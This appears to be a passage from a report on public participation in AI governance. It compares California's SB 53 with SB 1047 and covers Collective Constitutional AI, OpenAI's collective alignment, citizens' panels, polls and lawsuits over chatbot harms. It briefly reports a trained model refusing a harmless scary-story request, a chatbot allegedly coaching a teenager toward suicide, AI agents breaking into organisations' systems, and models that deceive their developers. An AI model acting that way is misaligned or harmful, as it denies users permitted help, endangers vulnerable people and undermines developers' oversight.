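| Identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power | Yes | Not a main recommendation | Dropped |
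| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Not a main recommendation | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations | No amount | $1 million per violation |

The fines in the vetoed bill could have been far larger. A developer that spent $200 million on computing for a model could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation, twenty times the maximum under SB 53. But that fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 allows a fine simply for failing to publish a required document.

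SB 53 mostly requires companies to tell the public or the state what they are doing. A hospital, for example, can read a lab's safety plan, but the state can't stop a release on the grounds that the plan is poor. SB 1047 would also have let the state penalise a company for carelessly releasing a dangerous model.

### Expert advice or industry lobbying

The timing suggests the experts had some influence. Wiener added the transparency rules soon after their final report and said he was following its recommendations, and Newsom credited the report when he signed the law. Newsom had appointed the experts, so rejecting a bill based on their work would have been awkward. That probably helped the bill more than any new idea in the report, since the vetoed bill had already included safety plans, accident reports and whistleblower protections.

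Lobbying explains the omissions better. Companies had objected most strongly to liability and to restrictions on release, and neither came back. But the experts had not asked for either, so their advice could also explain the omissions.

The audit requirement helps distinguish the experts' influence from the industry's, because the experts favoured outside assessment and much of the industry disliked mandatory audits. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. This requirement was removed in September, shortly before the final votes. The experts' report cannot explain the removal, but a wish to satisfy the companies and the governor can. However, the public record does not show who asked for the change, and some supporters of regulation also doubted that there were enough competent auditors.

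Newsom said he vetoed the earlier bill because it regulated models by their size, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. His stated reason therefore explains little of the difference between the bills. This suggests he was more concerned about how much the vetoed bill required of companies than about which models it covered.

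The industry was also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while several trade associations opposed it. OpenAI urged the governor to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. The law partly allows this, since the state may let a company meet its duty to report accidents by following a comparable federal standard.

The experts therefore seem to have helped a transparency law pass, while the prospect of another veto kept it weak. The sponsors, who again included Encode and Economic Security California Action, brought a bill back after the first veto, and without them the report might have had no bill to influence.

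### How the law has worked

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and developers have published safety plans under it. OpenAI, for example, published the framework it also uses for Europe. Many labs already had such plans as voluntary policies. The main change is that a lab now risks a fine if it does not follow its own plan.

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing that by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording had been unclear.

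In this dispute, publication allowed a small group with no access to the company to compare what it had promised with what it released, and to make a specific accusation. But the group could not take the matter further, because only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

The rules on accident reports leave many incidents uncovered. A reportable incident generally involves death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 may not qualify, because an agent can enter a database without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own in ways that increased the risk of serious harm.

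The public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a hospital administrator who suspects that a frontier model caused a serious accident doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it. The office has until January 2027 to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents, so outsiders don't yet know how often people have used the reporting system.

From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, after hearing from "stakeholders". The law lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies as examples. It does not mention consumers, workers or patients, but the department may consult them.

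### How many governments explain what they did with comments

Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. This gives governments a reason to explain what they did with people's comments.

Two international indices published in 2026 come close to counting the governments that explain how they handled public comments, but neither gives a direct figure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on questions including whether officials had published a summary of comments on AI policy or an explanation of how they had handled them.

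The answers to that question are reported only as part of a broader rating for public participation. Nearly 40% of the 24 countries, or about nine, reached the top two of the five levels. Any country that had consulted the public since 2024 and published an account would have reached one of these levels, but so could a country that had held a consultation and had a complaints channel covering AI. So at most about nine countries had both consulted and published an account, and the true number may well be lower.

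The 24 countries in this estimate are probably more open than average, because the researchers chose them partly for the availability of public information. They also recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence, so a government with a poor website could have been wrongly marked "no".

The other index is broader but less specific. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* found that only 36 of 135 countries (27%) had working arrangements for civil society organisations to take part in governing AI. The researchers found only 31 examples of governments consulting a range of interests as a step in carrying out their AI policies. The evidence covers November 2023 to September 2025, so it excludes later arrangements such as the EU's Advisory Forum.

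A country can score well on the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) while giving civil society little opportunity to take part. The indicator for civil society's role in policy makes up 10% of one of five equally weighted parts, or 2% of the total score before any penalties. A government also gets credit for holding a consultation, whether or not it explains what it did with the responses.

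Parliamentary committees in Britain offer a better model of openness. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's rules for frontier AI. The gaps include the lack of any legal power to inspect models before release or to halt their deployment, and the lack of compulsory accident reporting.

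Readers can trace many of the committee's conclusions back to evidence. For example, the committee says Britain could become a leading exporter of services that check AI systems, and a footnote cites questions 6 and 7 of an April hearing. The public transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), numbers each question and names the witnesses, so readers can check whether the committee misunderstood a witness. The report also lists the written evidence that the committee published.

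However, the committee decides whom to invite. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the October hearing began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of four AI companies then had to respond immediately, and government officials and the state's AI Security Institute appeared last. This was a tougher test for the companies than a private meeting, but the announcement mentions no patients, workers or consumer groups.

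The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, with Parliament holding it to account and research institutions advising it. Affected people would then influence these decisions mainly through the politicians they elect. They can also send written evidence to the committee, which has opened a new call for evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety.

The government must also respond to a committee's recommendations within two months. This deadline applies to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published in September. The government's reply on the ten gaps is due in January 2027. It may reject every recommendation, but readers will be able to compare its reasons with the evidence.

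## Asking a cross-section of the public: exercises run by labs and citizens' panels

Open calls for comment mostly attract people who already follow a subject and have time to write. Labs and governments have therefore also recruited groups meant to match the population in characteristics such as age, gender, region and income. Organisers can use these groups to learn what people who would never answer an official notice think about AI. But so far, labs have mostly asked participants how a chatbot should behave.

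### How organisers choose people and question them

A citizens' panel is a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, and organisers usually draw lots twice. They might send invitations to 10,000 random addresses, get 300 acceptances, and then draw 60 names from the 300 in proportions that match the census. People who accept are probably still more curious about AI than people of the same age and income who ignore the invitation. Paying members and covering childcare narrow that gap but do not close it. Labs mostly rely on survey companies, which often recruit from people who have already signed up to answer questionnaires.

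Small panels can easily miss minorities. Suppose that 5% of people rely on an internet-connected medical device. A random group of 11 has a 57% chance of including none of them (0.95¹¹), and a group of 60 has about a 5% chance. A random survey of 1,000 people would include about 50 of them and could estimate most opinions to within about three percentage points, but respondents wouldn't hear one another's views.

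Organisers can question the people they recruit in three main ways:

- Polling: everyone answers the same fixed questions. Many respondents have given the subject little thought.
- Online voting on statements: participants write short statements, such as "hospitals should get two months' warning", and vote on one another's. They can raise points that the organisers missed, but they do not debate them.
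- Deliberation: participants read briefings, question experts and talk in small groups before they answer or write recommendations. This takes much longer and costs more per person.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented lab exercise used the second method. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document of written principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to find out whether the public could write one. CIP, as the organisation is known, liked Anthropic's method because written principles steer a model directly and the public can read them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

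1. Recruitment: a survey company found 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, but could not match them by race. The researchers accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because trials without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense.
2. Statements and votes: the researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add statements of their own after 30 votes. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.
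3. Selection: software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups.
4. Rewriting: the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles.
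5. Training: a model compared pairs of possible answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train the model.

The filter in the first step makes the sample less representative than it looks. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and presumably fewer had discussed such tools in the past month. A retired nurse who had never used a chatbot, but whose hospital was about to buy one, could not have taken part.

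### How a popular statement can fail

To stop a large group from outvoting a smaller one, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the shares together. Suppose 700 participants belong to one group and 300 to the other, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Agreement overall | Score |
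|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 630 (90%) | 120 (40%) | 75% | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Second | 602 (86%) | 258 (86%) | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| Third | 700 (100%) | 219 (73%) | 92% | 1 × 0.73 = 0.73 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement fails even though three-quarters of all participants support it, and the other two pass. When both groups support a statement equally, each needs slightly more than 85% agreement.

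The researchers took the 95 highest-scoring public statements only because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. Each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, the estimate of a group's agreement can easily be ten percentage points off, so chance probably decided whether some statements near the cut-off were included.

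The test protects minorities by excluding statements that divide them from the majority. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed, so the constitution included neither. Principles such as "Choose the response that is most friendly" passed easily. Excluding divisive statements may be right for a chatbot, but it would not help a lab that has to choose between two groups' interests.

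*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles chosen by most participants would also bind users who disagree. The multiplication reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the example above, the third statement passed even though 81 members of the smaller group did not agree with it.

### What the public model did differently

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, on accessibility for disabled people, and on describing good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

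The models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge, against 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 85.2%. Another test measured stereotyping with questions that the text did not answer, such as which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the standard model slightly more harmless, but the gap corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was barely statistically significant.

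Some principles had effects that participants probably did not expect. One required the model to choose the "least scary" response, and the public model then refused a user's request for a scary story. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing how a model would apply them. Huang and colleagues suggest that future exercises show participants examples of a model's behaviour and let them discuss the statements.

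The exercise changed Anthropic's products slightly. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Few of the consultations in Washington or at the summits produced such a traceable result. Still, Anthropic chose which principle to adopt and was free to adopt none.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples of chatbot behaviour instead of abstract statements. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a third of them lived in the United States. Every participant had to read English, though they could explain their views in their own language.

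Each participant saw five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

The 80% figure does not show that the public approves of the Model Spec. Participants never read the document, and OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from OpenAI's rules.

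OpenAI's researchers drew up proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and tested new wording. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model then checked against participants' stated reasons. The second way was slower, but the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs that someone was suicidal, which the automated method had missed. The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main outcomes:

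| What participants supported | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Accepted, by clarifying the existing wording | The old text was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Rejected | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product development |

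The rejection is easy to defend because a participant who sees one user ask for a tailored political message may find it harmless, while OpenAI has to consider someone who asks for a million of them. But the participants had no chance to hear this argument and change their minds, and OpenAI did not ask them whether they accepted its final proposals.

OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially those that apply across its whole platform. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that matter most for safety. The exercise counts as consultation on the five-level scale from information to veto.

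### Meta's forums and the experiments of 2026

In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative forum on AI chatbots for Meta, which owns Facebook, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, discussed it in small groups by video, questioned experts, and answered the survey again. They were generally willing to accept chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. A 2024 forum on AI agents included people from India, Nigeria and South Africa, and several other companies joined Meta in sponsoring another forum in 2025.

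Comparing people's answers before and after a discussion shows how far information and argument change their minds, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had tested. But Meta helped choose the topics and still wrote its detailed rules in private. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal guidelines had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and removed the passages that allowed this. A sample of parents would very likely have objected to those passages if Meta had shown them the text.

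Researchers at Meta and elsewhere also surveyed 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). They found considerably more variety in what people wanted than in the answers that leading models gave. This is a problem for exercises like OpenAI's, because participants can only choose among the answers they are shown. OpenAI tried to address this by having a model write answers from several viewpoints, but those answers may not have included what a farmer in Kenya would want.

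In January 2026 OpenAI published more data from its 2025 participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants mostly wanted the chatbot to warn the manager about legal penalties and challenge the stereotype. In a follow-up study with 982 people, answers that scored better on such criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

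Outsiders can use the data to see why people preferred an answer, and can use the criteria to test any lab's model. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also stress that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, which has not promised to follow them.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment from November in which 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. The experiment used three methods. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion on her behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed her and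 wrote the policy alone.

Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having a representative better than leaving everything to a single model. Representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. For example, if the single model had scored 3 out of 5 for satisfaction and direct participation 4, representatives would have scored 3.68.

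In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured an AI agent's influence by how closely the budget the group adopted matched the one wanted by the simulated person it represented. If that person wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% between four priorities and the group gives each 25%, then 20% of the money is in the wrong place and the match is 80%. Agents had more influence when told to write long messages or be less cooperative, and those built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other companies' models. A user who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, could therefore gain an advantage over other people.

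Even people who took part directly in this study each talked only with machines, so it cannot replace a discussion among people from different backgrounds. Unlike most of the earlier exercises, the study dealt with safety policy, but its purpose was to test a method, not to set Google's budget.

### Citizens' panels in Britain and Belgium

Panels convened for governments can discuss laws and jobs as well as chatbots. Britain and Belgium provide two early examples.

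| | People's Panel on AI, Britain | Citizens' panel on AI, Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The campaign group Connected by Data | The Belgian government, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers |
| Members | 11 | 60 |
| Length | Several days around the Bletchley summit in autumn 2023 | Three weekends between February and April 2024 |
| Recommendations | Among others, a global body to govern AI, a central role for citizens in British AI policy, and a continuing panel | A set of messages for EU leaders on subjects such as education, work and human control |
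| Official response | The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to reply | The government used the results as a contribution to the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029 |

The British panel observed public events held alongside the summit, and its members presented their conclusions to an audience that included people from government and industry. They got more of a hearing than the unions outside Bletchley Park, but like the summit's guests, they came too late to influence the declaration. The government did not make the panel permanent.

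Belgium's panel had more members, more time and an official sponsor, but its timing was also poor, because EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act two months before it first met. The panel's members could still influence later policy, but general messages about education or human control are hard to trace in a five-year plan that every EU government helps shape.

The two panels asked for different kinds of things. It is easy to check whether a government has created a permanent panel. A government can much more easily welcome a recommendation that people should stay in control of AI without doing anything about it. Future organisers could ask officials to commit in advance to answering each recommendation by a fixed date, as the British government must do for parliamentary committees.

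### Whether anyone asks about building or releasing a model

The main objection to the labs' exercises is that they let people influence how a chatbot behaves, while the company alone decides whether to build the model and when to release it. Participants discussed how friendly Claude should be or whether ChatGPT should write erotica. The labs didn't ask them how much risk of a cyberattack was acceptable, or whether Anthropic should drop its promise to stop training.

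Huang and colleagues partly accept this. They write that their method does not cover companies' organisational and governance decisions, and that it could do harm if it distracted people from the need for public input on those decisions.

The pattern is common in commercial AI. Kallina and colleagues looked at 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, and 26 of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to share power over decisions. Only 11% of the practitioners they surveyed cited giving affected people some control as a reason for involving them. Most aimed to meet customers' needs or make a product easier to use. No interviewee described working out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. Practitioners who thought their system affected the public were no more likely to involve the public than those who did not.

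Commercial pressure explains much of this. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what outsiders wanted could conflict with their company's business interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said that managers responded only to the danger of "bad press". A frontier lab has much more money at stake in a release than the average software firm, though it may also be more public-spirited.

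Anthropic claims that its method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The transparency claim is justified, since anyone can read both constitutions and the anonymised votes, but the accountability claim is weaker because participants could not make the company use their principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In its account of the 2025 exercise, the company added that larger changes would need more deliberation and more expert advice.

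A chatbot's behaviour is also a safety matter. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a rule on how to answer a suicidal teenager may affect more lives than a month's delay to a release. On such a question, a cross-section of the public that includes parents and former patients has knowledge that engineers lack.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the *California Law Review*, criticizes Anthropic's current constitution more sharply. That constitution gives the company more say than users and business customers over what Claude should do. The paper argues that a very thorough document can appear to settle questions that legislatures and the public should decide, such as whether to use AI to choose bombing targets. It seems right about bombing, but a detailed public document also gives critics something specific to criticize, and a vaguer one would leave Anthropic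 with just as much power.

The need for secrecy is the labs' best practical argument against public panels on releases, since they can't show 60 randomly chosen people how a model breaks into hospital computer systems. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could deliberate on private information that companies and governments can't readily share. People would have to trust an AI representative whose reasons they couldn't check and which the lab might have built. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism faced the same difficulty with human representatives.

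A simpler solution is to consult a panel on the general rule. Its members could spend three weekends deciding how much time hospitals should get to repair their systems before any lab releases a model that finds software flaws. They would need to know how long repairs take and what would be lost by delaying a release, but not how any particular attack works. The lab or a regulator could apply the rule when a model was ready.

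### What polls say about regulation and a pause

Pollsters do ask about the larger decisions. Austin cites a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

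These figures are good evidence that most Americans want more caution than the White House does, but weaker evidence of support for any particular policy. The question about a pause combines two things, so someone who only opposes a data centre planned near their town might say yes. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 6% want a pause but not immediate federal regulation, although a pause would be hard to enforce without it. Many people were probably expressing general unease more than choosing between policies.

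The Quinnipiac question is better because it mentions a drawback, slower development. But it doesn't specify how much slower development would be or who would write the standards, so supporters of a federal agency and supporters of a body run by the labs could both answer yes.

Labs have started polling too. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for what it calls the Public Record, and plans to repeat the survey regularly. The sample is large enough to compare fairly small groups, and random error for the whole sample is about half a percentage point. The survey also reached people who don't use AI, who don't appear in a lab's own usage data. However, Anthropic chooses the questions, and a large sample would not correct for bad wording.

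Unlike a poll, deliberation measures what a similar group of people would think after hearing the arguments. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum became somewhat more positive about AI after their discussions. This does not contradict the polls of 2026, because the forum covered chatbots in four countries, took place before the accidents of 2026, and did not include a question about a pause.

Stanford's researchers could make a direct comparison by asking a thousand Americans the *Journal*'s question about a pause, letting them question a lab leader who wants a pause, an official who opposes it and a hospital manager, and then asking again. If support stayed near 63%, it would be harder for officials to dismiss that support as a passing mood. If it fell to 40%, campaigners for a pause would have to find out which argument had changed people's minds.

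## Lawsuits, testimony and open letters from people without a seat

In panels and polls, a lab or a pollster chooses the questions. People nobody consulted have raised their own concerns by suing companies, testifying to lawmakers, petitioning state officials and publishing open letters. They have had the clearest results on how chatbots interact with teenagers. Campaigns to slow or stop frontier AI development have achieved much less.

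### Families who sued over a child's death

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after becoming deeply attached to the company's bots. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia accused the company of lacking proper safeguards and of responding inadequately when her son wrote about harming himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

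Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

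On September 16, 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who withheld her name testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Raine said his son first used ChatGPT for homework and later came to confide in it. Several changes followed the lawsuits and the hearing, but the evidence that the families caused them is stronger for some than for others.

| Date | What changed | Link to the families |
|---|---|---|
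| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT | Partly inferred: OpenAI had promised them on the day the Raines sued, but others were also pressing it |
| October 13, 2025 | California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | Documented: Garcia campaigned for the bill |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s | Inferred: several families were suing, but the company cited questions from regulators and news reports |
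| January 7, 2026 | A court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case | Documented: she was the plaintiff |

OpenAI's parental controls let parents restrict features and be notified if their child seems to be in distress. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) reports that the company designed them with help from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also written to OpenAI on September 5 about the death of a young Californian. The Raines' suit very probably hastened the release, but OpenAI might have added similar controls later without it.

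California's legislature approved SB 243 days before the Senate hearing, so the hearing can't explain why the bill passed. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January 2025, and Garcia joined him in publicly supporting it. The law requires companies to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When a company knows a user is a minor, its companion chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

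Some child-safety groups wanted a stronger law and withdrew their support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill could lead to a total ban for minors. In Washington, two senators proposed such a ban in October 2025, but Congress had still not regulated companion chatbots a year later.

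### What the courts have decided so far

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand a company's internal emails and test results, which outsiders rarely get through a consultation. A settlement usually ends that process. Character.AI and Google also settled four other families' cases, and Duffy found that the terms were not available. Days later, Character.AI and the plaintiffs' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's recent safety measures. The families may well have got what they wanted, but other parents can't check the praise against the evidence a trial would have produced.

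Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle 13 cases against OpenAI together, including the Raines', so that the plaintiffs could share evidence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case against the company about a man who killed his mother and himself. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

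State governments then took up many of the same complaints. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also cite agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, so lawsuits that began over a chatbot's conversations now also cover how a lab tests its frontier models.

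### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a company that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure that would end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had power over the plan because they protect charitable assets. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose, so campaigners petitioned these two officials.

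In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published a letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, wanted the charity's assets to go to an organisation independent of the company. In May, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, saying it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with both attorneys general. This is unusually direct evidence of outside influence, although the officials' legal power probably mattered more than the letters.

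In September 2025, Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked both officials to reject a plan to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the company. The officials announced their agreements with OpenAI on October 28.

| What campaigners wanted | What the agreements provided |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | Largely obtained: it appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
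| Safety comes before profit | Partly obtained: directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions |
| The nonprofit's board is independent of the company | Mostly not obtained: within a year, at least two of its directors had to be people who were not on the company's board |
| Investors' profits stay capped, with the excess going to the charity | Not obtained: the nonprofit received about 26% of the company, then worth some $130 billion |
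| The assets go to an independent charity | Not obtained |

The agreements also put the safety committee under the nonprofit and gave the committee the power to halt a model's release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend board meetings. OpenAI already had a safety committee with similar powers, so the main gain is that the company can no longer weaken it without facing the attorneys general.

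Credit for these safety terms is harder to assign than credit for the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general had their own concerns, and in their September letter they connected the teenager's death to their review of the restructuring. OpenAI also promised them it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. The families may therefore have influenced an agreement about corporate control without setting out to.

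### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

A year later, on November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge in San Francisco to issue two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones without human control.

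The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. They cite break-ins by AI agents and warn of a permanent loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence.

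The plaintiffs also quote the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These quotations make it hard for the labs to dismiss the risk as fantasy. But an executive can believe a technology is dangerous and still believe, as Anthropic's leaders do, that it is better for a careful company to build it.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of safety problems much stronger than the case for this order. He argues that the complaint equates an incomplete understanding of AI models with an inability to control them, although regulators allow aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict perfectly. A freeze would also be hard to supervise. If a new model were better at finding tumours but worse at programming, the judge would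 have to decide whether it was "more capable".

By November 13, no court had ruled on the claims, and none of the companies had filed a response. Four of the five already faced the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Settling the new case by promising to slow down together might give the subscribers better evidence.

### Why standing is an obstacle

To sue in an American court, a plaintiff needs standing, which in federal court means an injury of its own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The injury must have happened already or be imminent, so believing that a company is doing something dangerous is not enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away people who feared secret surveillance because the harm was not "certainly impending".

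The Raines had standing because they had lost their son. Someone who fears a future cyberattack has a much weaker claim to standing. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that would cost 50 million people $100 each. The expected loss is $50 million, enough to justify considerable precaution. But nobody has lost anything until the blackout happens, and by then it is too late to order a delay of the model.

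The rule still serves a purpose. Without it, Public Citizen could ask one judge to stop a release while a software company asked another to speed it up, and neither judge would have heard from most of the people affected. Courts therefore tend to leave general risks to elected lawmakers. This works less well when lawmakers are deadlocked and officials settle the rules in private.

The federal rule does not bind California's courts, which is probably one reason the nonprofits sued there. But since a 2004 ballot measure, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

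In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court made it easier for organisations to show the loss they need to sue under the state's unfair competition law. A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that diverting resources in this way can count as a loss if the group was responding to a threat to its mission and not preparing a lawsuit. A year later, in a case about abortion pills, the US Supreme Court set a stricter rule for federal courts, saying that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

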